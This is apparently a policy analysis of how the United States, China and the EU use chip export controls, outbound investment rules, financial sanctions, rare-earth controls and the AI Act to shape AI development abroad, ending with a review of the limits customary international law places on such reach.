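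The threshold also limits the rate of computing but not the total. A Chinese company could use 750 H100s for a month or for three years without putting the data centre over the threshold. Section 744.24 is therefore a poor template for an agreed limit on training runs, which would have to count the operations used to train each model.

### Splitting the work

A customer that wants more computing power could rent from several providers. Seven hundred H100s come to about 11.1 million TPP, just under the threshold. Five such rentals would provide 3,500 chips, enough for about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days if splitting the work across providers didn't slow it down.

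BIS anticipated the simplest way around its limit, which is to split computing power between sites. It adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. An operator with two linked buildings in Johor therefore cannot claim a separate allowance for each. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

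It is less clear what happens when five unrelated operators each rent out 700 chips and the customer connects them. Together, the sites might meet the definition of linked data centres, but the operators might not know about one another. The licence requirement depends on knowledge, so an operator would not be responsible for facts it had no reason to suspect. A customer could also avoid the question of whether the sites are linked by giving each a separate job that doesn't require a fast link to the others, such as testing designs, generating training data or answering users' queries.

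Dividing the rental among several customers is a less effective way to stay under the limit. Morrison Foerster's account implies that a data centre must add together the computing power it provides to all the covered companies. Ten Chinese start-ups renting 100 H100s each would then bring the data centre's total to 15.8 million TPP, although none would come near the limit alone. BIS's introduction to the rule refers to providing computing power to "an entity", which leaves some room to argue that each customer counts separately, and the firm lists the method of aggregation as a key issue for public comment. Renting through a middleman should not help, because the rule covers indirect access and data centres must investigate who owns and controls their customers.

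Much of this checking will fall to companies. Nvidia had reportedly already told cloud customers in early November to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). That test is much looser than the BIS threshold. If revenue is proportional to the number of chips rented, a data centre with 10,000 H100s could pass while renting 4,900 of them to Chinese customers, which is more than six times the computing power that requires a licence. Nvidia then warned customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*). A cloud company that depends on Nvidia for new servers has reason to be stricter than the law requires.

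### Model weights and American expertise

A state that controls access to chips may still want to control the models trained on them. Someone who has a model's weights can run it without its developer's help. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a single hard drive.

The Diffusion Rule put model weights on the export control list for the first time, under entry 4E091. The entry covered certain advanced "closed-weight" models, whose developers keep the weights private. Sending such weights to a server in another country would generally have needed a licence, with exceptions for companies from partner countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also wrote a direct product rule for weights, so a model that a foreign company trained abroad on controlled chips could have come under American law. BIS abandoned the Diffusion Rule days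 before companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025.

Even if the 4E091 control on model weights had been in force, it would have done little to restrict AI services. A user in Shanghai who sends a question to a model in Oregon receives an answer but not the weights. The law firm Wiley notes that BIS has historically found no export when foreigners use software on an American server, as long as they cannot download it and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology.

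US rules also restrict what Americans abroad may do to support certain weapons programmes and foreign military intelligence, even if they supply only their labour. BIS said in May 2025 that such support could include helping to train an AI model for those uses. An American engineer in Johor could therefore break the law by tuning a model for Chinese military intelligence, even if the chips had arrived legally. Helping a Chinese retailer build a shopping assistant would generally be allowed, unless another restriction applied to the customer.

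### Companies' own bans

The US government has occasionally acted against foreign use of particular models, as it did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in 2026. Otherwise, the main barrier to a Chinese company using an American model is usually the developer's terms of service.

OpenAI publishes a list of the countries and territories where it supports access to its models, and mainland China and Hong Kong have not been on it. In July 2024 the company began blocking software connections from unsupported places. A location-based list would not by itself exclude a Chinese company's office in Singapore.

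Anthropic closed that route in September 2025 by barring any company, wherever it operates, that is more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions such as China. Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore, for example, would be barred. This ownership test resembles the one in the suspended Affiliates Rule but covers far more companies, because it applies to any parent headquartered in an unsupported region, even one that is not on the Entity List.

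Developers can apply such bans faster than a government can write a regulation, and they can close an account in a country where American officials have no powers. But they can lift the bans when they choose, and each ban covers only one company's products. Enforcement also depends on knowing who the customer is, but a developer sees only the details on the account, and a user can disguise their location or buy access from a reseller.

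### Distillation

A company that gets past a ban can use the model's answers to improve its own model through distillation. It sends the stronger model many carefully chosen questions and trains a weaker model to imitate the answers. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model against the competitor's terms.

In February 2026, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was trying to distil American models and that people linked to the company had got round OpenAI's access restrictions. Later that month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, its AI model. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which an ordinary business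 customer could easily produce. Anthropic said that resellers spread the traffic over many accounts, so when it closed one, another replaced it.

Critics replied that American developers had also trained on other people's writing without permission, and they questioned how much the Chinese companies had gained. Anthropic attributed about 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax. Assuming 2,000 tokens per exchange, the total would be 26 billion tokens, less than 0.2 per cent of what DeepSeek used to train V3. That is too little text to build a model from scratch, but a company could still gain a good deal from it, because answers that show how a strong model writes code or works through a problem are much more useful per token than ordinary web pages.

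Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, weakens an access ban because a company that gets access even briefly can save the answers and keep them after its accounts are closed. The company still needs a capable model of its own and the chips to train it, so limits on computing power restrict how much it can do with those answers.

### When the weights are public

Once a developer has published a model's weights, none of these restrictions can recall them. Anyone can download, copy and share them, and American export regulations generally do not cover published technology and software. Entry 4E091 therefore exempted published weights. It also exempted private models trained with less computing power than the most powerful published model, since restricting them would have achieved little.

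Chip controls still affect large-scale uses of a public model, such as serving millions of users or retraining it extensively, but running a single copy takes far fewer chips. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the trillion-weight model from the earlier example would fit on two servers with eight chips each. Those 16 chips have a combined TPP of about 253,000, roughly 2 per cent of the threshold in section 744.24. A Chinese company could rent them in Malaysia without the data centre needing a licence under that section, unless other Chinese customers there had already used up the allowance. A government that fears what a single copy could do therefore has to act before publication, through rules on the developer or the training run.

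## What can limits on financing stop?

A government can also restrict the money a developer raises before training. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, searched a commercial database and found 2,299 investment deals in Chinese AI companies between 2015 and 2021. American investors took part in 17 per cent of them. The deals with American investors raised $40.2 billion in total, though CSET could not tell how much of that was American money. The US Treasury is also concerned that experienced investors bring managerial help, contacts and a reputation that attracts other investors.

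### The outbound investment rule

Since 2 January 2025, the US Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024) has limited US investment in Chinese companies that work on AI, semiconductors or quantum technology. It applies to US citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organised under US law, and anyone in the United States. The rule counts Hong Kong and Macau as part of China.

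Suppose a Californian venture fund wants to buy 5 per cent of an unlisted AI developer in Hangzhou. If the developer used more than 10²³ operations to train a model, the fund may invest but must notify the US Treasury within 30 days of completing the deal. If the developer used more than 10²⁵ operations, the fund may not invest at all. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the ban starts at 10²⁴. Very few laws regulate investment by the amount of computation used in training.

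About 760 H100s is the most that can serve Chinese customers without a licence under the November 2026 chip rule. A data centre with that many, running at 40 per cent of peak speed, would pass 10²³ operations in four days but need more than a year to reach 10²⁵. DeepSeek's V3 took roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is between those two thresholds, so the fund could buy a stake in a developer whose largest model took the same amount, as long as it told Treasury.

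The rule covers some investments regardless of the model's size. The fund may not invest in a developer that intends its system for military, government intelligence or mass surveillance use. It must report an investment in a developer that intends its system for cybersecurity or controlling robots. If the developer is on the Entity List, any deal the fund would otherwise only have to report is illegal.

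The fund has to find out which category applies. Treasury holds investors responsible for what they could have learned through "a reasonable and diligent inquiry", which includes questioning the company and seeking written assurances. But Treasury judges investors by what they knew, or should have known, at the time of the deal, so a stake bought lawfully apparently stays lawful if the company later trains a much larger model that the investor had no reason to expect.

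American investors cannot escape the rule simply by working through a foreign company. A US parent must report its foreign subsidiaries' deals and take all reasonable steps to prevent banned ones. According to the copy of the regulation in AGORA's *Outbound Investment Security Rule (U.S. Treasury)* (2024), an American executive at a Singaporean fund may not approve a deal that the rule would bar an American from making, but may step aside and let colleagues decide.

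The rule has large exceptions. Americans may generally buy shares that trade on a stock exchange, so they could invest in the Chinese developer MiniMax after it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The rule also doesn't cover ordinary loans, only those that give the lender a share of the profits, a board seat or something similar.

Investors sent Treasury roughly 100 notifications in about 21 months, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). In October 2026 Treasury announced its first penalty, fining the American company Amidi $200,000. Amidi had not reported that a Chinese fund it controlled put about $92,000 into the robotics and AI company Noematrix, according to *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026). The fine was more than twice the investment, which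 gives small investors a reason to file. However, Treasury has few people to look for larger violations. Congress authorised up to $150 million for the programme, but the administration asked for less than $10 million and seven new staff, according to Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026).

### A proposal to drop the thresholds

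The original rule rested on an executive order, which a president can revoke. In December 2025 Congress gave the rule a basis in statute by passing the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act), part of the annual defence authorisation law. The act extends the rule beyond China to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and, while the Maduro government lasted, Venezuela, according to Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025). The additions take effect only through new Treasury rules.

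Treasury proposed those rules on 22 October 2026. They would ban American investment in covered companies that develop any AI system, whatever its purpose or the size of its training run, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026). The proposal's term for AI is "super intelligence". Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* explains that Treasury dropped the thresholds because AI advances too fast for a single figure to identify the advanced models. The draft still exempts deals of $50,000 or less and purchases of listed shares, according to Wiseman and Tang's *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026). The comment period closes on 7 December 2026. The law requires a final rule by 13 March 2027, and the thresholds remain in force until then.

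A flat ban is easier to apply because an investor does not have to work out how many operations were used to train a model. But it treats a small maker of warehouse robots the same as a developer of frontier models. If Treasury adopts it, the United States will no longer have a working rule based on training size that governments seeking a common limit could adapt.

The proposal would also make it harder for a Chinese company to escape the limits by moving abroad. Manus, a Chinese AI start-up, moved to Singapore, and in 2025 Treasury reviewed an investment in it by the Californian firm Benchmark Capital, according to Mondaq's *Treasury's Latest Moves*. Rhodium Group says Treasury struggled to justify the review. The proposal would cover a company anywhere if a Chinese person can direct its management or if its main business activities are in China.

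American allies have done less. In January 2025 the European Commission asked EU member states to review their investors' deals in AI, semiconductors and quantum technology going back to 2021, but it did not ask them to block any. The British government can examine some outward investments under its National Security and Investment Act if the foreign company or asset has a connection to the United Kingdom. Japan's foreign exchange law has long required advance notice of outward investment in a few fields, such as weapons manufacture. None of these measures depends on the size of a training run. Rhodium Group expects Washington to press its trading partners for matching rules, partly because European companies could otherwise make investments that their American competitors cannot.

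### Lenders, insurers and payments in dollars

The outbound rule does not stop a bank from lending to a Malaysian-owned data centre in Johor. But if the operator borrows $700 million towards a $1 billion project, its lenders will expect to be repaid from the rent, so they will ask whether the main tenant could be added to the Entity List. Loan contracts often let lenders demand early repayment if the borrower breaks sanctions or export control laws, and insurance policies often exclude claims that would expose the insurer to sanctions. A chip rule can therefore make a project hard to finance even though it places no duty on the bank.

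Governments could also act through export credit agencies, the public bodies that lend money or guarantee loans to help their country's exporters. An agency could refuse to back the sale of servers or cooling equipment to a project that rejected a training limit. The US government has used such financing for the opposite purpose, directing it towards exports of American AI systems in an executive order of July 2025.

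The United States has more power over payments made in dollars. When a Malaysian bank pays a Taiwanese server maker in dollars on behalf of a data centre operator, the money normally passes through accounts at banks in New York, a process known as dollar clearing. If Treasury had put the operator on its main sanctions list, the New York bank would have to block the payment. The Malaysian bank could avoid that by paying in another currency.

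Secondary sanctions are meant to close off that escape by penalising foreigners who deal with a sanctioned party, even when the deal has no link to the sanctioning state. Treasury could warn the Malaysian bank that it would lose its New York accounts if it served the operator in any currency. Other governments dispute the legality of secondary sanctions.

### How the Iran sanctions made banks choose

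In 2010 Congress made foreign banks choose between Iranian and dollar business. It authorised Treasury to cut off from the US financial system any foreign bank that handled significant transactions for certain Iranian banks. The choice was easy for a large European bank, because its dollar business was worth far more than its Iranian business. Such a bank also had reason to fear the ordinary sanctions on payments through New York. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to moving money through the United States for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba, and agreed to pay almost $9 billion.

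In 2018 the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran and restored its sanctions. The European Union wanted trade to continue, so it forbade its companies to comply with the sanctions. It also allowed its lending arm, the European Investment Bank, to finance projects in Iran. The bank's president declined because lending there would have endangered the bank's ability to raise money on world markets. France, Germany and the United Kingdom then set up a company called INSTEX to settle trade with Iran without dollars. It completed one transaction, for medical goods, and closed in 2023.

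The threat of being cut off from the US financial system works less well on a bank that does little business there. In 2012 Treasury cut off China's Bank of Kunlun, which had little business in the United States and went on handling Iranian trade for years. A government determined to finance an unlicensed training run could set aside a similar small bank for the purpose. Washington could threaten the country's largest banks instead, but cutting off one of China's would disrupt trade and lending around the world, including in the United States.

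Washington has used few of these tools against AI development, as the table shows.

| Tool | Use against AI development by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Limits on private investment | In force since January 2025 for China |
| Ban on investment in any Chinese AI developer | Proposed in October 2026 |
| Ban on buying a listed company's shares | Used in 2021 against SenseTime, a Chinese facial-recognition company, over surveillance of Uyghurs |
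| Pressure from lenders and insurers | A side effect of the chip controls |
| Refusal of export credit | No known use |
| Dollar clearing and secondary sanctions | No known use to stop a training run |

The COINS Act allows but does not require the president to sanction Chinese companies with significant operations in defence or surveillance technology, as the law firm Latham & Watkins points out. The nearest precedent for secondary sanctions on technology concerns Russia. Since December 2023, foreign banks have risked losing their American accounts if they finance Russia's arms industry or help to supply it with certain goods, including materials for making semiconductors.

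### Developers that can pay their own way

A single training run can be cheap by the standards of a large company. An H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so 10²⁵ operations take about 7 million chip-hours. If renting a chip costs an assumed $2 an hour, the run costs $14 million, and one ten times larger costs $140 million. Salaries and failed experiments add to the total.

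Limits on investment constrain start-ups without revenue, and companies that must borrow billions to build a data centre, more than developers that already have a source of money. Alibaba announced in February 2025 that it would spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, and it can draw on the income of a large existing business. DeepSeek trained V3 with backing from its founder's hedge fund.

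Start-ups in China can also turn to the state. KrASIA's *Beijing takes the reins of dollar-starved unicorns* describes local governments replacing foreign investors. The developer Z.ai's shareholders, for example, include funds backed by the cities of Beijing and Shanghai. State money may come with conditions that founders dislike, but they can buy the same chips with it.

Sovereign wealth funds and other state-owned investors are another source of financing. In 2024 Prosperity7, the venture arm of Saudi Arabia's state oil company, invested in Z.ai, then called Zhipu. The American rule does not bind a Saudi investor unless Americans control it or direct the deal. Washington has more influence over the Gulf states through chips, as G42's sale of its shares in Chinese companies suggests.

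Heavy use of financial pressure may also weaken it. After Western governments sanctioned Russia's banks in 2022, Russia and China moved most of their trade into roubles and yuan. China runs its own system for clearing cross-border yuan payments. A data centre that buys Nvidia's chips will still usually deal with suppliers who want dollars, but one that buys Huawei's can pay in yuan. Dollar sanctions would therefore be least effective against the projects that chip controls also fail to reach.

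### Why American money left Chinese AI

American investment in Chinese technology fell sharply long before the outbound rule existed. US venture investment in China dropped from $17.4 billion in 2018 to less than $4 billion in 2019, according to Rhodium Group figures that Park reported for the newspaper Asia Economy. The report attributed the drop to a cooler market as well as the trade war. Foreigners' share of Chinese venture investment fell from 54.8 per cent in 2018 to roughly 20 per cent in 2023, according to ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*.

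President Biden ordered the restrictions in August 2023, which sped up investors' retreat from China, according to ChinaTalk. Many international firms split off their Chinese arms or left in anticipation of the rule. The rule also affects investors who are not making a deal themselves. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) describes pressure on venture funds from the institutions that finance them. By the first quarter of 2025, American investors provided under 2 per cent of Chinese technology venture funding, according to China Innovation Watch's *China's tech VC squeeze widens* (2025).

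There were other causes in the same years. S&P Global (2024) cites Beijing's funding of its own industries and American subsidies that made investment at home more attractive. Total Chinese venture funding fell by about 38 per cent in the first seven months of 2025. An analyst quoted in Crowdfund Insider's *China VC Funding Value Down by Nearly 40% YoY* attributed the fall to cautious investors and domestic difficulties.

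AI held up better than other sectors. Its share of Chinese venture investment rose from 11.7 per cent in 2023 to 20.5 per cent in 2024 and was still 19.6 per cent in 2025, the rule's first year, according to PitchBook's *Where Capital Is Flowing in China’s AI Market* (2026). Total investment was shrinking, so AI companies may have raised less even with a steady share. But if the rule had severely cut their funding, their share should have fallen further. The rule probably hastened an American withdrawal that was already well advanced, and it may have kept investors from returning after DeepSeek's success.

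In April 2026, The Next Web's *China plans to block US investment in its top AI firms* reported that Beijing intended to block American investment in its leading AI companies without government approval. Any further decline in that investment will be even harder to attribute to Washington.

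## How do China and the European Union project their own AI rules abroad?

China and the European Union each control something that AI companies need, though neither can cut off the world's supply of Nvidia chips. China refines more than 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). These 17 metals go into products such as strong magnets and materials that chipmakers use to coat silicon. The EU has about 450 million consumers, and most large AI developers want to sell to them.

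### Controls on rare earths in foreign goods

On 9 October 2025, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) claimed authority over certain goods made in other countries. Suppose a German factory makes motors for chip-making machines, with magnets that contain Chinese dysprosium, a rare earth. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) would require the factory to get a Chinese permit to ship a motor to Taiwan if the dysprosium made up at least 0.1 per cent of the motor's value, or $10 for a $10,000 motor. The usual American de minimis threshold of 25 per cent would allow up to $2,500 of controlled content.

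Expensive goods are more likely to fall below a percentage threshold. The notice's compliance guide extends the threshold to finished products that buyers can use on their own, so a $200 million chip-making machine would be covered only if it contained at least $200,000 of the listed Chinese metals, and it probably contains less. But the machine's spare motors would still need permits, and it can't run for long without spare parts.

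The notice also covered some foreign goods because of the refining or magnet-making technology used to produce them. The law firm Jones Day (2025) calls this the Chinese version of the American foreign direct product rule. MOFCOM copied a third American idea by extending restrictions to subsidiaries in which listed companies hold a controlling stake of 50 per cent or more. BIS had issued its own Affiliates Rule less than two weeks earlier.

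MOFCOM would generally refuse permits for military uses. It would review applications case by case when the goods were for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, which includes all leading AI chips, or for AI research "with potential military uses". That phrase could describe work on almost any capable general-purpose model, so MOFCOM had a lot of discretion. The notice set no limit on training.

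China suspended the October controls for a year after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. The provisions on foreign-made goods were due to start on 1 December, so they have not taken effect, and nobody knows whether MOFCOM could trace a small amount of Chinese material, such as $10 of dysprosium, through a German factory. On 9 November 2026, a day before the suspension was due to end, MOFCOM extended it to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The American suspension of the Affiliates Rule ends on the same day.

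China has kept its older controls on the metals themselves. Since April 2025, exporters in China have needed a licence for each sale of any of seven rare earths, including dysprosium, according to Global Rift. Beijing can still refuse to supply the German factory, but it has put off controlling where the factory sends its motors. A separate suspension allows sales to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers use. That suspension now runs until 27 January 2027, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

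### Laws against obeying foreign rules

Since 2020, China has also adopted laws that punish companies for carrying out other countries' measures against it. MOFCOM's unreliable entity list, created that year, covers, among others, foreign companies that stop dealing with Chinese ones without an ordinary commercial reason. In October 2025, MOFCOM added TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes Huawei's chips apart to see who made them. MOFCOM's 2021 blocking rules allow it to forbid compliance with a particular foreign law. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, also from 2021, allows the government to freeze the assets in China of anyone who helps make or carry out measures it considers discriminatory.

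China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) issued its first blocking order against American sanctions on 2 May 2026, and that order did not concern chips. According to the law firm Reed Smith, it told Chinese citizens and companies not to comply with sanctions on five Chinese firms that Washington accused of trading in Iranian oil.

In April 2026 China's cabinet, the State Council, issued a stronger regulation, Decree 835. Under it, the Ministry of Justice decides whether a foreign measure is unlawful. It considers whether the measure breaks international law, whether the foreign state has enough connection with the conduct it is regulating, and whether the measure harms China. Once the ministry announces that a measure is unlawful, nobody may carry it out or help to do so. The government can put foreign companies that disobey on a "malicious entity list", freeze their assets in China and stop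 them trading there. Chinese companies that lose money as a result of the disobedience can sue those foreign companies in Chinese courts.

The decree lets only Chinese citizens and organisations apply for permission to comply with a foreign measure, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on “Malicious Entities”*. A Malaysian company apparently could not apply. Under a companion regulation, Decree 834, foreign companies that disrupt supplies to Chinese ones can face investigation and trade restrictions, according to Jones Day's *Caught in the Crossfire* (2026).

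By August 2026, China's Ministry of Justice had made two findings under Decree 835. Both concerned EU demands for information during subsidy investigations, one into the scanner maker Nuctech and the other into the online retailer JD.com. The ministry had not put anyone on the malicious entity list or ordered a particular company to disobey a foreign rule, according to CMS's *State Council Decree 835*.

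Beijing has used its older powers more readily. In July 2026 the EU imposed sanctions on several Chinese companies over Russia, and within about 24 hours MOFCOM put 14 EU entities on its export control list, according to CTILS's *China's Export Control and Counter-Sanctions Regime* (2026). In August Beijing punished an American firm, Compliance Testing, for helping the US telecommunications regulator act against Chinese companies, so firms that do technical work for a foreign regulator also risk retaliation.

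China's response to the American rule on rented computing has been milder so far. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry called the rule "long-arm jurisdiction" on 17 November 2026. MOFCOM said the same day that it would take countermeasures if Washington insisted "on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Neither ministry declared the rule unlawful under Decree 835, a step that would have forbidden companies to comply. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that the two leaders met two days later but left their disputes over AI chips unresolved. China still made a concession on 24 November, a week after its threat, by extending its suspension of the gallium and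 germanium controls.

### Keeping American chips out and AI companies in

Beijing has also reduced Washington's leverage by telling Chinese companies not to buy some of the chips that Washington lets Nvidia sell them. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Two months later, Reuters reported that the government had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove any foreign chips. Washington loses little influence over a state-funded data centre by refusing it chips that Beijing already forbids. Chinese developers have to train on slower hardware as a result of Beijing's restrictions.

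The Chinese government also tries to stop AI companies from taking Chinese technology abroad. In December 2025 the American company Meta paid about $2 billion for Manus, a start-up that had moved from Beijing to Singapore in July. In January MOFCOM said it would examine whether the sale complied with Chinese laws on export controls, technology transfer and outbound investment, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that officials argued Manus still relied on Chinese talent and technology. They also barred its founders from leaving China.

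*China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026) reports that China's planning agency banned the deal in April 2026 and told the parties to withdraw. By August the companies had cancelled it and Manus was preparing to operate independently again, according to *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (CNA, 2026). Neither Manus nor Meta had its headquarters in China, but Manus's founders were within reach of the Chinese police. Manus's move to Singapore therefore did not put it beyond the control of Beijing or the US Treasury, which had reviewed its American funding.

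### A Malaysian company caught between them

Suppose a Malaysian company owns 3,000 H100s and leases 1,000 of them to an AI developer in Shanghai. That is above the American threshold, so the company has until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or reduce the lease.

To apply for a licence, it would need to tell BIS about its customer, and the developer might be reluctant to help. Since July 2026, Chinese companies that invest abroad have had to comply with China's secrecy and data rules before they give evidence to foreign law-enforcement bodies, according to CTILS. A licence application may not count as such evidence, but a cautious developer would check with Beijing first.

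If the Malaysian company ended the lease instead, Beijing could investigate it under Decree 834 for disrupting supplies to a Chinese firm. If the Ministry of Justice had also declared the American rule unlawful, the developer could sue for its losses under Decree 835. Cutting the lease to 750 chips would bring it below the American threshold. The developer would keep three-quarters of its computing power and have a smaller loss to claim.

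The company might consider replacing the Nvidia chips with Huawei's Ascend processors. But in May 2025 BIS warned that using Ascend chips could break American export rules. MOFCOM replied that anyone who helped enforce the warning could be breaking China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, which could include a company that refused the chips because of the warning. That same month, a Malaysian deputy minister announced plans to deploy 3,000 Ascend chips, and her office withdrew the announcement within a day or so.

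The company's choice will depend mostly on what it could lose to each government. At $2 per chip-hour, the lease earns about $17.5 million a year and the full 3,000 chips earn about $53 million. The company also needs American approval to buy more chips. If it owns nothing in China, it will probably obey Washington. A Chinese court could award damages to the developer, but the developer could collect in Malaysia only if a Malaysian court recognised the judgment. If the company's parent also owns a $200 million factory in China, Beijing could freeze assets worth more than 11 years of the lease's rent.

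### How the EU's AI Act applies abroad

The EU bases its authority on where AI is sold and used. Article 2 of the AI Act covers anyone who puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. It also covers companies outside the EU if people in the EU use their system's output. For example, an Indian company that uses AI to rank job applicants for a Dutch employer must comply even if all its staff and servers are in India.

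The act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers must document how a model works, give information to companies that build on it, and publish a summary of the training data. Those outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Developers that publish their weights under a free and open licence are exempt from some of these duties, unless the model poses what the act calls systemic risk.

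The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will. It must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce any serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The US outbound investment rule uses the same threshold to stop Americans from funding certain Chinese developers, while the EU lets developers of any nationality exceed it if they accept these duties.

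Developers must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, under which publishers can generally refuse to let companies copy their work for commercial AI training. According to the act's introduction, this duty applies wherever the training took place. A developer in Texas that wants to sell in France would therefore have to respect a French newspaper's refusal, even if copying its articles were legal in Texas. Some lawyers doubt that the EU can require this, because copyright law normally governs only copying within its own territory, and the introduction to an EU law helps courts interpret it but does not create duties by itself.

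The EU's AI Act generally doesn't apply to research and development before a model goes on the market, and it exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes. A developer that never offers its model in Europe can train it with any amount of computing power. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its models that handle images from European users, blaming unpredictable regulation. If a developer clearly excludes the EU market and another company builds the model into a European product, the Commission's guidelines treat the second company as the model's provider.

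### Enforcement and American objections

The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself and tell the developer to fix problems. It can also require the developer to restrict the model's availability in Europe, withdraw it or recall it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

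Large fines are likely to take time. The Commission took about two years to fine the social media company X under a different law, the Digital Services Act. The Commission may also struggle to collect fines from a developer with no money or staff in Europe. In January 2025, Italy's privacy regulator questioned DeepSeek, which replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The regulator ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, and DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores.

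Most large American developers signed the Commission's voluntary code of practice for complying with the act. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The US government had lobbied against the code, and Vice President JD Vance had warned in February 2025 that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry". In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on American chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. He did not single out the AI Act, but European developers train on Nvidia hardware, so Washington could use its control of chips to weaken the EU's rules.

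### Chips, materials and customers

The three powers can make different demands on a foreign AI developer, and each leaves different ways out.

| Source of pressure | What it can make a developer do | How the developer can escape |
|---|---|---|
| American control of chips | Give up certain customers, report on its hardware or accept conditions on its use | Rent below the threshold, use chips it already has or switch to Huawei's |
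| Chinese control of rare earths | Little directly, but its chip suppliers may have to disclose customers or wait for permits | Rely on suppliers that hold stocks, buy metals refined elsewhere or redesign their parts |
| Access to the EU market | Test and document its models, report incidents, or withdraw a model from Europe | Stay out of the European market |

A chip ban can stop a training run before it begins. China's rare earth controls act more slowly, because installed chips keep working while the factories that make new ones run short of parts. Chipmakers could not quickly replace Chinese supplies after their stocks ran out, because a new refinery takes years to build. The EU can usually act only once a developer offers a model for sale, and a government that trains a model for its own armed forces has no need to sell it in Europe.

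## Does international law allow this kind of economic pressure?

Customary international law, the rules that states follow because they consider them binding, limits when a state may regulate conduct abroad. No general treaty lists the permitted cases. A state needs a genuine connection with whatever it regulates, and *The Extraterritorial Reach of US Export Control Law* (Voetelink, 2023) sets out the connections that other states recognise.

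A state may regulate conduct on its own territory, including acts that start abroad but finish inside its borders. It may regulate its nationals wherever they are, so BIS can forbid an American engineer in Johor to help Chinese military intelligence. Under the protective principle, it may also regulate foreigners whose acts abroad threaten its vital interests, such as spying or forging its currency. American lawyers also developed the effects doctrine, under which a state may regulate foreign conduct that has a "direct, substantial and reasonably foreseeable" economic effect at home. Other states increasingly accept that doctrine in competition law, but it remains controversial.

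The table applies these grounds to the foreign direct product rule, the November 2026 licence requirement for data centres that serve companies headquartered in China, and secondary sanctions.

| Ground | Foreign direct product rule | Headquarters test for cloud customers | Secondary sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | Weak when the goods never enter the United States | Weak when the chips, operator and customer are all abroad | Covers accounts in New York, but not a deal between foreigners |
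| Nationality | Covers Nvidia's own sales, but not a Singaporean reseller's | Same; the customer's Chinese nationality gives only China a claim | Covers American banks, but not foreign ones |
| Effects | Weak, because any economic harm in the United States is indirect | Weak for the same reason | Usually weak |
| Protection of vital interests | The best argument, if the goods threaten US security | The best argument, but the test also catches commercial models | Depends on what the sanctioned party does |

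Voetelink accepts that the protective principle can justify the foreign direct product rule, because BIS has based each recent version at least partly on national security. But Voetelink still considers it a big step from espionage and counterfeiting to another country's AI research, and wants the US government to better explain why each extension is necessary. *How to Criticize U.S. Extraterritorial Jurisdiction, Part II*, an online essay, argues that applying the rule to foreign companies abroad appears to violate customary law.

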